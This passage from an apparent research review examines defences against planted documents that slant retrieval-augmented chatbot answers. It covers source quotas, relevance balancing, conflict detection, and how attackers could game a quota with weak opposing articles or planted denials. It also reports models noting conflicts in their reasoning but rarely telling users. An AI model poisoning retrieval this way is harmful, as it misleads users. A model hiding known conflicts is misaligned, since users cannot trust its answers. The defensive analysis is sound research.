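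Some slant remained in the other four models. With supporting documents planted, they still scored between +0.045 and +0.063 after the defence, and three of the four scores were clearly above zero. The researchers don't know whether the remaining slant comes from the models' trained priors, the model that labelled the answers or the style of the planted documents.

A comparison of the quota with maximal marginal relevance suggests that counting planted documents isn't enough to judge a defence. Maximal marginal relevance, a standard technique, picks relevant documents that differ in content, though they can still all argue for the same side. In the index with opposing documents, it let through an average of 0.90 planted documents per question, slightly fewer than the quota's 0.99. But its answers leaned further towards the attacker's side, at −0.148 compared with +0.038 for the quota alone.

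The quota depends on its classifier, which correctly labelled 90.5 percent of the planted documents. For 23 to 30 percent of questions, at least one of the five documents the model received was mislabelled. One planted text supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier mistook the attack for opposition to the machines. Because of two such errors, the set for that question, which was meant to be balanced, contained four supporting documents and no opposing ones, and the defence had raised the number of planted documents from three to four.

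An attacker who knew about the quota might plant two weak articles for the opposing side and get them ranked highly. Each side would still have two places, but only the attacker's side would have good arguments. The paper doesn't test this. The score is also an average across topics, so it could be near zero even if individual answers were one-sided in opposite directions.

The defence adds little computing time. Classifying 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5 percent of the time needed to write an answer. On an ordinary processor, the share was about 16 percent. The defence didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on the clean index, and a model judging the answers rated their coverage of arguments about half a point higher on a five-point scale.

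Zhao and colleagues balance the answers instead of the documents. Their system predicts how each document will affect the model's lean, given where the document appears in the context, and then looks for the most relevant set that should bring the average lean close to zero. With five documents, Llama 3.1 8B's lean went from −0.25 to +0.04 with almost no loss of relevance. With three, Qwen2.5 7B's went from −0.47 to +0.05, but relevance fell to 0.81 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant documents available. Gemma 2 9B's lean barely changed. Like Kim and colleagues' retrained retriever, this method can offset a slant from training, but it may have to give the model a lopsided set of documents.

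### Having the model report the conflict

A model could also detect that a document contradicts its training and handle the conflict openly. Ye and colleagues built a system for this, Transparent Conflict Resolution, which gives the model estimates of how closely the document matches the question's subject, how consistent its facts are and how likely the model is to answer correctly without the document.

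The system detected conflicts between factual statements with an F1 score of 0.843, compared with 0.712 for ordinary prompting. On trivia questions, Llama 3 8B's knowledge-gap recovery, which measures how well good context fills gaps in the model's knowledge, rose from 42.4 to 69.2 percent. The system increased the model's parameter count by 0.3 percent and kept 94 percent of its speed.

The paper also claims a 29.3-point cut in cases where misleading context replaces a correct answer, but its results table doesn't support this. The table marks lower figures as better, yet the figure for Llama 3 8B on the same questions rises from 19.5 to 61.9. The label may be backwards, because elsewhere the paper treats a fall in this measure as damage, but the change would still be 42.4 points rather than 29.3.

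Ye and colleagues suggest trusting the model's memory when its estimated ability to answer is above 0.7. In their tests, models above that level switched to the document's answer 4 percent of the time, compared with about 42 percent below 0.3. The rule makes sense for settled trivia. On a contested topic, though, a model may be confident because it has read one side's claims many times, and the rule would then stop the document from correcting the model's slant.

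The "transparent" signals are also for the system and its developers. They steer the answer without telling the user that a conflict exists. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) measured how often models mention the conflict. Every prompt contained one, but only about a third of responses flagged it. Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. The models were least likely to flag conflicts on the psychology questions, which also misled them most.

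Models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep their trained answer. This doesn't establish that making a model mention conflicts would help it resist false documents, because a model may flag a conflict only when it is already likely to reject the document. A model can also flag a conflict with a correct document and keep a wrong trained answer.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes a method that keeps both the model's memory and the retrieved documents as sources. It attaches a learned confidence to each fact from memory and has an explicit setting for how far to trust the documents. An operator could, for instance, set this higher for a medical library than for the open web.

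A model can reliably report its trained answer only before it sees any documents, since Sun and colleagues found that models can't dependably set aside what they have read. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) selects its test questions with a suitable procedure. The model answers without tools and is then asked whether it stands by that answer, which helps separate a belief from a guess. Adding these steps to a chatbot would require at least one extra model call per question.

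For a disputed fact, such as the effect of California's wage law on jobs, the reply could give the answer the model learned in training, the retrieved estimates and a reason they differ. On a matter of judgement, saying which side the model leans towards would conflict with rules such as OpenAI's, which tell models not to take a stance on most moral questions. The reply could still mention that most of the retrieved documents argue for one side.

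### False balance

If someone asked whether human activity is warming the climate, a quota would give two places to documents denying it and two to documents affirming it. The search would go down to the fiftieth result to find enough denials. The reader could easily conclude that scientists are evenly divided.

The researchers reply that balance is only for certain questions. *Factual Yet One-Sided* limits its quota to controversies that have evidence on several sides and no widely accepted answer. Zhao and colleagues likewise state that equal shares are not a general requirement. This is a good answer for pure matters of judgement, but many questions also depend on facts. One of the paper's own questions, whether it is wise to sell birth control without a prescription, depends partly on medical evidence about safety.

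A quota also requires a way to separate contested questions from settled ones, and every method has a weakness. If the system looks for disagreement among the retrieved documents, an attacker can make a settled fact look contested by planting denials, and the quota will then reserve places for them. A publisher can also make a real controversy look settled by filling the results with one view, so that the quota never applies. If the model sorts the questions itself, its training determines which views are included. A list kept by the developer would be easier to inspect, but it would reflect the developer's judgement and couldn't cover every question.

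Choosing trusted sources raises the same difficulty, whether through a blocklist, a reliability score or a database of curated fact-checks. Mistral vetted websites, for instance, but its chatbot still cited Xinhua in support of the false Taiwan petition.
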